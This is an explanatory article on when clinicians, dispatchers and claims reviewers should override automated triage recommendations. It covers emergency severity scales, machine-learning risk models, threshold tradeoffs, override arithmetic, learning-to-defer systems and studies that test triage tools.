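# When people override automated triage in medicine and insurance

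## How automated triage works and what counts as an override

Triage means sorting cases by how soon they need attention or who should handle them. Emergency departments do it because patients often arrive faster than doctors can see them, ambulance services because calls can outnumber vehicles, and insurers because they receive more claims than their staff could examine individually. In automated triage, software does part of the sorting. It uses facts about a case to recommend an urgency level, a place in a queue, or a route such as payment, denial or further review.

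A nurse, doctor or dispatcher can usually change the software's recommendation. So can a claims reviewer, who is the adjuster, nurse or physician deciding a claim for an insurer. An override is a decision by one of these people that differs from a recommendation they have seen. It can help a patient whom the software ranked too low or delay care for one it ranked correctly, and the person deciding seldom knows at the time which it will do.

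### Five levels of urgency

Most US emergency departments sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. The emergency physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel devised it in 1998, and the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) reports that 94% of the country's emergency departments use it. A triage nurse assigns a level by answering four questions in a fixed order.

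Suppose a 67-year-old woman walks in with abdominal pain. The nurse first asks whether she needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing. If she were unresponsive, she would be level 1 and the questions would stop. She is alert and talking, so the nurse next asks whether the situation is high-risk, or whether she is newly confused or in severe pain or distress. Any of these would make her level 2. This step relies heavily on judgement. With abdominal pain, the choice between levels 2 and 3 can depend on vital signs, age and medical history, and the handbook cites research in which nurses' accuracy at this step was about 43%.

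If the nurse answers no, the third question is how many kinds of resource the woman will need before staff can admit, discharge or transfer her. A blood count and an electrolyte test count as one resource because both are laboratory tests; adding a CT scan makes two. Two or more resources mean level 3, one means level 4, and none means level 5 (such as a patient who only needs a prescription refilled). The last question is whether the patient's vital signs should make the nurse reconsider the level, as they should if an adult has a pulse above 100, takes more than 20 breaths a minute or has an oxygen saturation below 92%. The woman's pulse is 112, so after reconsidering, the nurse may raise her to level 2 or leave her at level 3.

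The scale therefore measures danger at the top and expected workload at the bottom. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) covered 5.3 million adult visits to 21 hospitals in northern California. Nurses assigned 61.4% of those visits to level 3, the middle level. When so many patients share a level, it gives staff little help in choosing whom to see next.

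### From inputs to a recommendation

Machine-learning tools try to separate those patients more finely. Their developers do not write the ranking rules by hand; they fit a statistical model to the records of past patients whose outcomes they already know. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, describe one such tool, which three US emergency departments in a single health system introduced between 2021 and 2023. (Levin and Steinhart work for Danaher, a diagnostics company.)

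The model uses information that staff routinely record when a patient arrives: age, sex, how the patient arrived, five vital signs, the main complaint and current medical problems. It estimates separate probabilities for critical care, emergency surgery and admission to hospital. The developers define critical care as admission to intensive care or death in hospital. The tool then compares each probability with a threshold, the score at which its recommendation changes. It recommends level 1 or 2 for patients with a high enough probability of critical care or emergency surgery, and uses the probability of admission to choose between levels 3, 4 and 5 for everyone else.

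For the woman with abdominal pain, the model might give a 3% chance of critical care, a 2% chance of emergency surgery and a 45% chance of admission. (These figures are invented.) If the threshold for level 2 were 5%, her chances of critical care and emergency surgery would both be too low, and her chance of admission would place her at level 3. Within seconds, the nurse's screen shows that level with a few reasons in ordinary language. The nurse then assigns that level or a different one. This choice affects how soon she is seen, because level 2 patients go to the front for evaluation, level 4 and 5 patients often go to a fast-track area, and level 3 patients typically wait longest.

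Some tools use more patient data than others. KATE, which UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts began piloting in 2023, also produces an ESI level, but it uses the patient's existing health record as well as the intake form. According to TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage*, the software can alert a nurse to something the patient left out. For example, a patient with a fever may not mention having sickle cell disease, which makes a fever far more dangerous.

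### Rules, trained models and language models

The oldest tools are rules that experts wrote down. They include the ESI and simple clinical scores such as CURB-65, which gives a patient with pneumonia one point each for confusion, raised blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, point out that because these tools are simple, a doctor can retrace every step from patient to score, notice when a patient does not fit the tool's assumptions, and justify a departure. For example, if a patient's confusion is due to long-standing dementia, the doctor knows to discount the point for confusion.

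Trained risk models use more information than methods that clinicians can work through by hand. A common type, gradient boosting, adds together many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Nobody can redo that sum at the bedside, so developers add explanations of the scores. The tool in the three US departments uses Shapley values, which show how much each input raised or lowered a patient's score. Saleem and colleagues warn that such methods only approximate how the model behaves around one prediction, and that two methods can attribute the same score to different inputs. An explanation that fits a clinician's intuition can also raise confidence in a wrong prediction.

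Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, accept a triage note as typed and can return a triage level with a written rationale. *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* tested them on assigning ESI levels from symptoms alone, as a member of the public might describe them, and with the first clinical data added. Because the output is text, a hospital may have no score on which to set a threshold. A fluent rationale can also include facts that are not in the record. Saleem and colleagues found few prospective studies of generative models in working emergency departments among those published up to February 2025.

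### The same chain in dispatch, radiology and insurance

Ambulance dispatch often combines rule-based software with a trained model. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) examines two Swedish centres that use both. A nurse interviews the caller using the rule-based software, which leads to a priority level. When two or more low-priority patients are waiting and one ambulance comes free, the model compares them. It has 2,367 inputs, most of them words, word pairs and coded answers from the call. The dispatcher's screen marks the patient with the highest risk score, in red if the model's confidence is high and orange if it is low. The dispatcher then confers with the nurses and sends the ambulance.

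Outside information is what a person knows about a case that the tool did not receive. For example, a dispatcher may know that a patient is lying outdoors in the cold or already has healthcare staff at their side. The Swedish researchers told dispatchers to keep a case out of the trial whenever such information would decide who got the ambulance.

In radiology, the queue is the list of scans waiting for a doctor to read them. Software checks each scan for signs of a problem such as bleeding in the brain and, if it finds any, sends an alert or moves the scan up the list. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Product Classification* describes triage software for lesions as giving the clinician no information from the image analysis beyond triage and notification. A radiologist who opens a flagged scan therefore still has to find the problem unaided.

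Insurers use the chain to choose a route for a claim:

- In prior authorization, the insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay. Software can compare a request with the coverage criteria, approve it, or pass it to a claims reviewer.
- For rehabilitation after a hospital stay, a model can predict how long the patient will need in a facility, and the insurer can plan its coverage around that date.
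- Software can pay a routine claim automatically if the amount, the codes and the policy all match, so that an adjuster never opens it.
- A claim whose score suggests fraud goes to an investigator, and payment may wait.

In a 2025 survey of 93 health insurers by US state regulators, 84% used AI or machine learning somewhere in their business (Kansas Legislative Research Department, *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance*, 2026). Among companies that sell individual major medical policies, 68% were using or exploring it for prior authorization approvals, and 50% for fraud detection. In an earlier survey of car insurers, claims handling was the most common use of AI or machine learning (Hilton, *NAIC survey*).

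### Recommendations that take effect by themselves

In the emergency departments described above, the software's recommendation has no effect until a nurse assigns a level. Other systems act on their recommendations unless someone intervenes. For example, an automatic payment goes out, and a scan that software has moved to the bottom of the list stays there until a radiologist reaches it or picks it out of turn.

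Under the US federal rule on scan-triage software, which FindLaw reproduces, the software may not remove cases from the reading queue, and the ordinary standard of care "remains the default option for all cases". Much of the benefit, though, seems to come from reordering the queue. According to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, Momin and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of these tools and found that software that reordered the list cut the time to a finished report by 43.7%, against 7.6% for software that only displayed a notice. But reordering can harm patients whose illness the software misses. In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) simulated a hospital's X-ray list and had to add a safeguard, because a missed finding sent the image to the very end and made the wait dangerously long.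 The software shows no alert for these patients, so the radiologist has nothing on screen to disagree with.

### What the score stands for

Records don't include a patient's need itself, so developers train models to predict something that is recorded, often hospital admission. Admission is an imperfect measure of need. The Emergency Nurses Association notes that some level 1 patients go home the same day. For example, someone with a severe allergic reaction or very low blood sugar can be close to death on arrival and well a few hours after treatment. A model trained only on admissions would tend to rank such patients too low.

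The Swedish dispatch tool estimates a caller's risk from the probabilities of four outcomes, which Spangler and colleagues call proxy measures: an abnormal first assessment by the ambulance crew, transport with lights and sirens, treatment by the crew, and hospital admission within 72 hours or death within 30 days. They weighted these 4:2:1:1 so that the combined score would behave like an established warning score that clinicians calculate from vital signs. The choice of weights can change which caller gets an ambulance. For example, if the four probabilities are 30%, 10%, 50% and 40% for one caller and 10%, 5%, 80% and 80% for another, their weighted averages are 29 and 26, so the first caller gets the ambulance. With equal weights, the scores would be 33 and 44, and the second caller would get it.

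In insurance, the gap between what a tool predicts and what a patient needs can be wider. MedCity News (2018) reported that nH Predict, a tool from the care-management company naviHealth, was built on 4 million patient records and produced a report on the patient's likely outcome at the start of a stay. How long similar patients stayed in a facility depended partly on what their insurers would pay for, so past stays cannot show how long this patient will take to walk again. naviHealth's *Can Value-Based Rehabilitation in Skilled Nursing be Achieved with PDPM?* (2019) reported that average stays had fallen from 18.7 to 14.1 days as facilities moved towards its targets, but called it "a gross misinterpretation" to treat 14.1 days as right for everyone. Patients have since sued over the tool's role in denials of coverage.

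### What a threshold trades away

Even with a well-chosen outcome, someone has to decide how high a score must be before a case counts as urgent. *Predicting Critical Outcomes in Suspected Cardiopulmonary Emergencies Using Dispatch Narratives* gives figures for a model that ranked about 10,000 emergency calls, 24.2% of which ended in a critical outcome. Scaled to 1,000 patients, 242 of them true emergencies, the results look like this:

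| Patients flagged as urgent | Emergencies caught | Emergencies missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 242 | 0 |
| Top 100 | 78 | 164 | 22 |
| Top 200 | 126 | 116 | 74 |
| All 1,000 | 242 | 0 | 758 |

Lowering the threshold from the top 100 to the top 200 catches 48 more emergencies and adds 52 false alarms. The second hundred contains a smaller share of emergencies than the first, and that share generally keeps falling further down the ranking, because the likeliest cases are ranked first. Researchers describe this tradeoff with two percentages. Sensitivity is the share of true emergencies that get a high priority, and specificity is the share of other patients who get a low one. Between the second and third rows of the table, sensitivity rises from 32% to 52% and specificity falls from 97% to 90%.

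People have to choose the threshold at which a model's estimate leads to a recommendation. *Evaluating performance and potential clinical benefit* set one Swedish model for injured patients at two thresholds, one that missed 5% of the severely injured and one that raised false alarms for 35% of the rest, and left the choice to the health organisation. The developers of a symptom checker for the public fixed their limits before testing it. According to *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, they would accept missing fewer than 5% of urgent cases, since missing none is unrealistic when no one can examine the patient. A nurse who disagrees with a recommendation near the threshold may accept the model's estimate but think the organisation set the threshold in the wrong place.

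### Overrides and errors

An upward override gives a case more urgency or more generous handling than the tool proposed. For example, a nurse might assign level 2 to the woman with abdominal pain when the screen shows level 3, or a claims reviewer might extend a rehabilitation stay past the predicted date. A downward override does the opposite, as when an adjuster pulls a claim out of automatic payment and refers it for a fraud inquiry.

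To override a recommendation, a person must first have seen it. In half of the Swedish comparisons, the computer stored the risk scores without displaying them, so a dispatcher who chose the lower-scoring patient disagreed with the model but did not override it. The definition does not depend on motive. The Emergency Nurses Association warns that colleagues sometimes press a triage nurse to downgrade a patient because the department is full. A nurse who gives way while a tool shows a higher level has made a downward override, and so has a nurse who downgrades a patient after noticing that they are better than expected from the numbers.

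Whether a ranking was right is a separate question, and the answer usually becomes clear later. Undertriage means ranking a case as less urgent than it turns out to be, and overtriage means ranking it as more urgent. Both people and software can make either error. Sax and colleagues defined the two errors with rules that a computer could apply to medical records. A level 3 patient counted as undertriaged if staff later used mechanical ventilation, for instance, and as overtriaged if the visit used fewer than two kinds of resource. By those rules, nurses undertriaged 3.3% of visits and overtriaged 28.9%.

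The low first figure is easy to misread because it is a share of all visits, and most visitors are not critically ill. Among patients who needed a critical intervention, about a third had received level 3, 4 or 5. Definitions of undertriage also vary. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reports undertriage rates of 2% to 17% for AI tools, and the lowest figure may reflect a stricter definition. Hindsight complicates all such counts, because a patient who is stable at the desk and collapses an hour later will be recorded as undertriaged even if nobody could have foreseen the collapse.

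Automation bias is following a tool when the evidence at hand shows it is wrong, or missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. The first is a wrong action, as when a nurse enters level 3 because the screen shows it, although the patient has turned grey and clammy. The second is a failure to act, as when a radiologist leaves an unflagged scan for the end of the shift despite a worrying note from the referring doctor. Neither appears in the records as an override, and a nurse who defers to the tool makes the same entry as one who reached the same level independently.

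Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring advice when following it would have been better. A manager at UMass Memorial Health told TechTarget that, in the first weeks of using the triage tool KATE, a nurse disagreed with it about how ill a patient was. About 20 minutes later the patient had a seizure, and the nurse concluded that the tool had been right. It may have been, but a seizure can also strike a patient whom any careful nurse would have judged stable, so one bad outcome cannot show whether the nurse ignored good advice or made a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

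## Theory: when a human departure can improve on the tool

Simple arithmetic can show when overrides improve results over many cases, although a single outcome cannot show whether an override was right. The argument is older than triage software. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a University of Minnesota psychologist, published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared experts' forecasts with those of simple formulas. In one of his examples, a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema on a certain evening. An observer who then learns that the man has just broken his leg should set the formula aside and predict that he will stay at home.

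The formula may still be good. It estimates how often people with this man's habits go to the cinema, and the broken leg moves him into a much smaller group for which the formula has no data. A triage nurse faces a similar case if a tool puts a patient with normal vital signs at level 4 and the patient's friend then hands her an empty paracetamol bottle. A paracetamol overdose can destroy the liver while the patient still looks well, so this fact outweighs everything on the screen.

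Clinicians sometimes object that statistics about groups never apply to an individual. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) answer with the example of a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and can choose between two six-chamber revolvers, one with five live rounds and the other with one. He would be foolish to think the odds made no difference just because he will play only once. They concede that it can be hard to decide which group a person belongs to. A broken leg matters because it changes which group that is.

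### Too many broken legs

Meehl did not think such cases were common. In 1989 he and two other psychologists, Robyn Dawes and David Faust, wrote in *Science* that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so they make more wrong corrections than right ones. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes an experiment of this kind in which participants had to pick the winners of a baseball award. The experimenters told them, correctly, that the candidate from the higher-placed team had won 70% of the time. Applying that rule every time would have given 14 right answers. Both experts and novices averaged fewer, and the experts did worse than the novices, apparently because they used the rule less often.

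When Dawes helped select graduate students at the University of Oregon, he had seen why exceptions are tempting. The department planned to reject applicants automatically if their grades and test scores fell below a cutoff. As a trial, Dawes secretly passed his colleagues the application of anyone below the cutoff who seemed to have a special strength. None received a rating high enough to have a chance of admission, because for each there was an applicant above the cutoff with a comparable strength. A fact that looks like a broken leg in a single case can turn out to be ordinary when someone compares that case with others.

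The wider evidence also favours formulas. Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies of health and human behaviour that compared experts with formulas. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the expert was clearly more accurate in eight. In most of the studies the experts had all the formula's information and more, so extra information often did not help them.

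This evidence bears on overrides only indirectly, because most of the studies compared an expert's whole set of predictions with a formula's. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had studied only a few settings in which people saw a formula's output and could change it. They also mention an exception from intensive care, where a doctor who had examined the patients predicted their outcomes better than a standard severity score did. An examination can give a doctor much more information than a baseball fan has, but a later version of the score did better than doctors' judgement.

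### What an override adds

Suppose that staff override a tool in a share r of all cases. In the remaining cases the final decision is the tool's own, so accuracy there stays the same. Among the overridden cases, let m be the share in which the tool was right and h the share in which the person was right. Then:

**change in accuracy = r × (h − m)**

For example, if nurses override 80 of 1,000 recommendations, and are right in 48 of those cases and the tool in 32, then r is 8%, h is 60% and m is 40%. Accuracy rises by 1.6 percentage points, so 16 more patients get the right decision. The Swedish dispatch trial provides real values for the formula.

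Both h and m refer only to the overridden cases. A nurse who is less accurate than the tool overall can therefore improve on it if she overrides it in the cases it gets wrong. Even a nurse who is more accurate overall can make results worse by overriding the tool when it is right.

If there are only two options, such as urgent and not urgent, either the person or the tool must be right whenever they disagree. Then h = 1 − m, and the change in accuracy becomes r × (1 − 2m), so overrides help only if the tool is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. With the five levels of the ESI, the person and the tool can both be wrong. If the tool is right in 30% of overridden cases and the nurse in 20%, overriding lowers accuracy even though the tool was usually wrong.

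This is a demanding standard when the tool is good. Suppose that a tool with two options errs in 5% of cases, which is 50 in every 1,000:

- If staff override 100 cases at random, the tool will have been right in about 95 of them. Overall accuracy falls from 95% to 86%.
- If staff override 100 cases and manage to include all 50 of the tool's errors, they also spoil 50 correct recommendations, and accuracy stays at 95%.
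- If staff override more than 100 cases, accuracy must fall, however skilled they are.

The same reasoning shows how strong the evidence for an override has to be. Before the nurse notices anything unusual, the odds are 19 to 1 that the tool is right. For the tool to be more likely wrong than right, she has to see a sign that is more than 19 times as common when the tool is wrong as when it is right. The empty paracetamol bottle is easily strong enough, but many clinical impressions are not. For example, a tool might rank 1,000 patients as not urgent, 50 of them wrongly, and a nurse might notice an unhealthy pallor in 60% of those 50 and in 10% of the other 950. She would see it in 30 patients who are urgent and 95 who are not. If she upgraded all 125, she would be right about only 24% of them, and overall accuracy would fall from 95% to 88.5%.

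A tool's error rate also varies from one kind of patient to another. If a nurse knows that the tool errs in 30% of cases like the one in front of her, the odds that it is right are only 7 to 3, and much weaker evidence is enough to justify overriding it.

### When one error costs more than the other

Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, but leaving a patient with sepsis in the waiting room is much worse than giving a bed early to someone with a stomach bug. Suppose a missed emergency is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, counting both harm to patients and money. If a patient's risk of being a true emergency is p, leaving them at a low priority has an expected loss of 20p, and upgrading them has an expected loss of 1 − p. Upgrading is better when 20p is greater than 1 − p, which is when p is above 1/21, or about 4.8%.

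If a miss is C times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + C). It is 50% when the two errors are equally bad, 17% when a miss is five times as bad, and 1% when it is 100 times as bad.

This reverses the conclusion about the nurse who upgraded every pale patient. If she had upgraded nobody, the 50 missed emergencies would have cost 1,000 units. She upgraded 125 patients, which left 20 missed emergencies, at a cost of 400, and added 95 false alarms, at a cost of 95. Her overrides cut the total by about half, to 495, even though 95 of the 125 were wrong and a hospital that judged her by accuracy alone would tell her to stop.

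If each type of error does as much harm as assumed above, a nurse should lower a patient's priority only if she is more than 95% sure that the patient is not an emergency. A person can therefore be right to make many upward overrides on moderate evidence and very few downward ones.

The figure of 20 does not appear in a patient's chart, and two people who agree about the risk may disagree about how bad each error would be. In insurance it also matters whose losses count. Suppose a model predicts that a patient can leave a rehabilitation facility on Friday, and that the harm to the patient from leaving too early would be four times the insurer's loss from paying for an unnecessary week. Extending the stay is worthwhile once the chance that the patient still needs it exceeds 1/5. A claims reviewer who counted only the insurer's bill for that week would never extend the stay.

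### Why crowding changes the threshold

Taken literally, these costs make upgrading all 1,000 patients slightly better than upgrading nobody. Upgrading everyone would produce 950 false alarms and no missed emergencies, for a total cost of 950 units, compared with 1,000 units for upgrading nobody. This result is absurd because upgrading everyone gives no patient priority, so the emergencies would wait as long as before.

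The calculation goes wrong because it treats every false alarm as equally harmful. An unnecessary upgrade takes a little staff time when the waiting room is empty, but when 30 people are waiting, it puts one patient ahead of others who may be sicker. If crowding raises the harm of a false alarm from one unit to four and the harm of a missed emergency stays at 20, the threshold for upgrading rises from 4.8% to 4/24, or about 17%. Correct upgrades also make other people wait longer.

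Crowding can also make a miss more harmful, because a patient whom the nurse wrongly leaves at a low level then waits for hours instead of minutes. Crowding does not change how ill a patient is, and it justifies requiring stronger evidence for an upgrade only if it increases the harm from false alarms proportionally more than the harm from misses.

### Testing for outside information

Overrides can help only if the person has useful information that the tool lacks or combines the same facts better than the tool does. The studies that Grove and Meehl collected suggest that people seldom combine facts better than a formula, so whether overrides help depends largely on outside information. Comparing a doctor's accuracy with the tool's will not show whether she has such information, because she may know something important that the tool lacks and still make more errors overall by weighing the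 other facts inconsistently.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test that avoids this problem. If two patients have identical recorded inputs, any algorithm that uses only those inputs must give both the same score. If doctors admit one and send the other home, and only the admitted patient turns out to need urgent treatment, the doctors may have noticed something the inputs left out, or they may have been lucky.

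To separate the two explanations, the researchers collect many such pairs and flip a coin for each one. On heads, they swap the two decisions, so the admitted patient counts as discharged and vice versa. They count the errors in the altered data, then repeat the coin flips and the count many times. If the doctors' choices within pairs were no better than chance, the real decisions should contain about as many errors as the altered ones. If the real decisions nearly always contain fewer, the doctors must have used information beyond the inputs.

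The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three US hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. The tool was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin, to score patients from 0 to 23. Guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. About 42% of patients had a bad outcome, defined as an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home.

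| Who decides | Patients admitted | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

The score was more accurate than the doctors, but the test found evidence that the doctors used information outside the score's inputs. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed errors in two. Swapping made no difference in the rest, for example because the doctors had admitted both patients. The real decisions were more accurate than those in all 1,000 altered versions of the data. Alur and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have considered patients' use of blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and are not included in the score.

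The result shows that the doctors had information beyond those nine facts. A computer might be able to use that information too, since a hospital could add blood thinners to the tool's inputs. Dawes and colleagues recommended adding any factor that clinicians think matters to the formula and testing whether it does. The study analysed ordinary admission decisions, not recorded overrides of a score.

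A follow-up, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), suggests that the information is useful only for some patients. The researchers divided the patients into seven groups within which a family of simple models could find no further useful pattern. Doctors' decisions still helped to predict outcomes within the groups, but adding them to the predictions for all patients reduced the average error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could easily be chance.

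The researchers then tried leaving doctors only the group in which their judgement added most, and automating the other 86% of decisions. Sensitivity fell from 99.7% to 97.4%, while the share of patients without a bad outcome who were admitted fell from 77% to 54%. If 42% of patients have a bad outcome, then for every 1,000 patients this policy misses about 10 more who need admission and avoids about 136 unnecessary admissions. It is better than leaving everything to the doctors only if a miss is less than about 14 times as bad as an unnecessary admission. At the ratio of 20 used above, the doctors should keep all the decisions. The researchers also caution that guidelines call for a sensitivity of at least 99%.

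### Software that chooses which cases to hand over

An override depends on a person noticing that the tool is wrong. Learning to defer instead trains the software to decide in advance which cases to handle and which to give to a person. Using the same reasoning as the override formula, the system estimates how often the model and the person are each right for each kind of case. If the model is right 90% of the time and a doctor 85%, the model keeps the case. If the model is right 60% of the time and the doctor 75%, the doctor gets it, provided that the gain is worth the doctor's time.

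*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the idea to a 2018 paper by David Madras and colleagues, who presented it as a way to make people and software more accurate and fairer together. In 2020, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag introduced a method that trains a predictor together with a second part that decides when to hand a case over, so the predictor can specialise in the cases it will keep. They also proved that, with enough data, this training aims at the best possible division of labour.

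CoDoC, a system Google researchers published in 2023, works with an existing medical model. It learns from past cases the scores at which clinicians tend to do better than the model, and sends new cases with those scores to a clinician. On past British breast-screening records, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual reading by two radiologists, without missing more cancers.

These methods depend on assumptions that a busy hospital may not meet, and recent work has begun to address them. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) extends the approach to a choice among several experts. Its analysis still requires training cases with known answers and a record of each expert's decisions, and it does not cover experts who change their habits or are unavailable. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) addresses availability with a system that learns while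 it works, where the penalty for handing over a case depends on how busy the experts are. The answers it learns from arrive late, and only for some cases, depending on which ones it handed over.

Another assumption is that a person's accuracy stays the same whatever cases the software sends. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found reasons to doubt it. They first tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, in which the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training images. When the methods sent about a tenth of all images to a person, they sent between 38% and 48% of the rarer class. Reviewers would therefore see the rarer class more often than it occurs among all the images.

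The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Participants whose images came mostly from one class made more mistakes on that class than people with a balanced set. This was true for both classes. They may have found a long run of the same answer suspicious and begun to doubt correct judgements. The experiment did not test clinicians with patients, so the size of the effect in a hospital is unknown. But the result means that h, the person's accuracy, can change with the cases the software selects.

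### Hiding doubtful predictions

A related proposal leaves every decision with the clinician but shows only some of a model's predictions. A second program, called an auditor model, estimates when the first model is likely to be wrong or is especially uncertain. For those patients, the clinician sees no prediction and so can't be misled by a wrong one.

Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, tested this in a simulation using emergency department records from Nashville and Boston. One model predicted at triage whether a patient would die or need intensive care, and another predicted at discharge whether the patient would return within 30 days. The researchers took the clinicians' original decisions from the records and used rules to simulate how they would respond to a prediction. The simulated clinicians always accepted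 warnings about some patients, such as those who were elderly or took many medicines, and accepted 20% of warnings about the others. They never lowered a patient's urgency because of a prediction.

The results below use AUROC, which is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen patient with a bad outcome above a randomly chosen patient without one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

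| Task and hospital | Clinicians alone | Model alone | Clinicians shown every prediction | Clinicians with the best auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Nashville | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Discharge, Nashville | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

At discharge, where clinicians were better than the model, showing them all of its predictions made their decisions much worse. The auditor prevented most or all of this harm, though clinicians in Boston would still have done slightly better without the model. At triage, where the model was better than the clinicians, the auditor removed useful advice as well as bad advice. A hospital therefore needs to know whether clinicians or the model are more accurate at a task before it can tell whether hiding predictions will help.

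The simulation cannot show how real clinicians would react. Brown and colleagues warn that staff may ignore a tool that appears only some of the time. Staff may also learn that the auditor removes doubtful predictions and then trust the remaining ones too much. That trust becomes dangerous if the patient population changes and nobody updates the auditor.

### Why overrides are hard to score

All these calculations require someone to know who was right, and an override can make that impossible to find out. Suppose a tool recommends level 3 for a patient with an early infection, and a nurse assigns the more urgent level 2. A doctor sees the patient within minutes and gives antibiotics, and the patient goes home two days later without needing intensive care. In the records, the tool appears to have been right and the nurse to have raised a false alarm, although her override may have kept the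 patient from getting worse.

The effect on the statistics can be large. If 30 of 100 patients given upward overrides would have deteriorated without early care, and early care saves 20 of them, the records will show 10 bad outcomes. An analyst would conclude that the nurses were right 10% of the time and the tool 90%, when the true figures were 30% and 70%. In the override formula, h − m would appear to be −80 points instead of −40. Downward overrides can also make the tool look better than it was. If a nurse downgrades a patient whom the tool predicted would need intensive care, and the patient gets worse during a three-hour wait, the prediction looks correct, although the patient might have been fine with prompt care.

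Dawes and colleagues discuss a similar problem in a study of violence on a psychiatric ward. Staff took precautions with the patients they expected to be violent, which may have prevented the violence and made good predictions look wrong. But Dawes and colleagues object to using this explanation without evidence, since anyone can defend a failed prediction by saying that it prevented the event.

Some outcomes never become known, which researchers call the selective labels problem. If an insurer refuses to pay for a treatment and the patient goes without it, nobody learns whether it would have worked. If an adjuster sends only some claims for investigation, any fraud in the rest stays hidden. A model trained on these records learns from the cases that earlier decision-makers chose to examine.

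The bleeding study reduced both problems without removing them. Emergency doctors decided whether to admit a patient, but a specialist usually decided whether the patient needed a procedure, and the researchers could see whether discharged patients came back. Alur and colleagues (2024) argue that a doctor's decision cannot change how severe a condition already is. This is a good argument for the severity of a bleed on arrival, but a weaker one for death or readmission within 30 days, which a hospital stay may prevent.

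The same difficulty affects any estimate of what would have happened if staff had followed every recommendation (a full-compliance estimate). For each overridden case, the analyst has to guess how the patient would have fared with different care. Researchers can avoid some of the guesswork by randomly assigning whether staff see the tool's recommendations and comparing all the patients in the two groups. This measures the effect of showing the recommendations, including any overrides that follow, but not whether a nurse was right about a particular patient.

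## Tests of the tools: where recommendations go wrong

An override can improve a decision only when the tool is wrong, so the tools' errors limit how much overrides can help. The broadest recent review, published by Ashour and El-Banna in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in October 2026, covers 27 comparative studies of triage with AI, other software or remote consultation. They could combine the results of only four, which tested how well models identify adults in emergency departments who will deteriorate or need critical care.

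The pooled area under the curve (AUC, the same measure as the AUROC in the auditor simulation) in those four studies was 0.874. This means the models ranked a patient who became critically ill above one who did not about 87% of the time. Results varied between hospitals, and the reviewers' calculations suggest that a new study could find an AUC anywhere from 0.80 to 0.92.

### What the measure leaves out

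An AUC summarises a model's performance at every possible threshold, but a department has to choose one. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 visitors are critically ill, and that the model's scores follow a bell curve of the same width in each group. A model with an AUC of 0.874 could then produce any of these results:

| Share of other patients flagged | Critically ill patients found (of 100) | False alarms (among 9,900) |
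|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49 | 495 |
| 10% | 63 | 990 |
| 20% | 78 | 1,980 |

In the middle row, staff would get about 16 false alarms for every critically ill patient the model found.

A model can also rank patients well but give them the wrong percentages. If the software doubled everyone's estimated risk, the order and the AUC would stay the same, but a nurse who upgrades patients above 5% would upgrade many more of them. Researchers test for this error, called poor calibration, by checking, for example, whether about 5 in 100 patients with a 5% score have the outcome. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, Mohamed, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that only three of 14 studies reported calibration, and only five tested the model on outside data. All 14 used past records, so they could not show how staff would have responded to the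 scores.

Some of a model's success in tests comes from easy comparisons, such as ranking an unconscious man ahead of someone with a sprained ankle, which any nurse would do. The score benefits a patient only if it changes what staff would have done and the change improves care.

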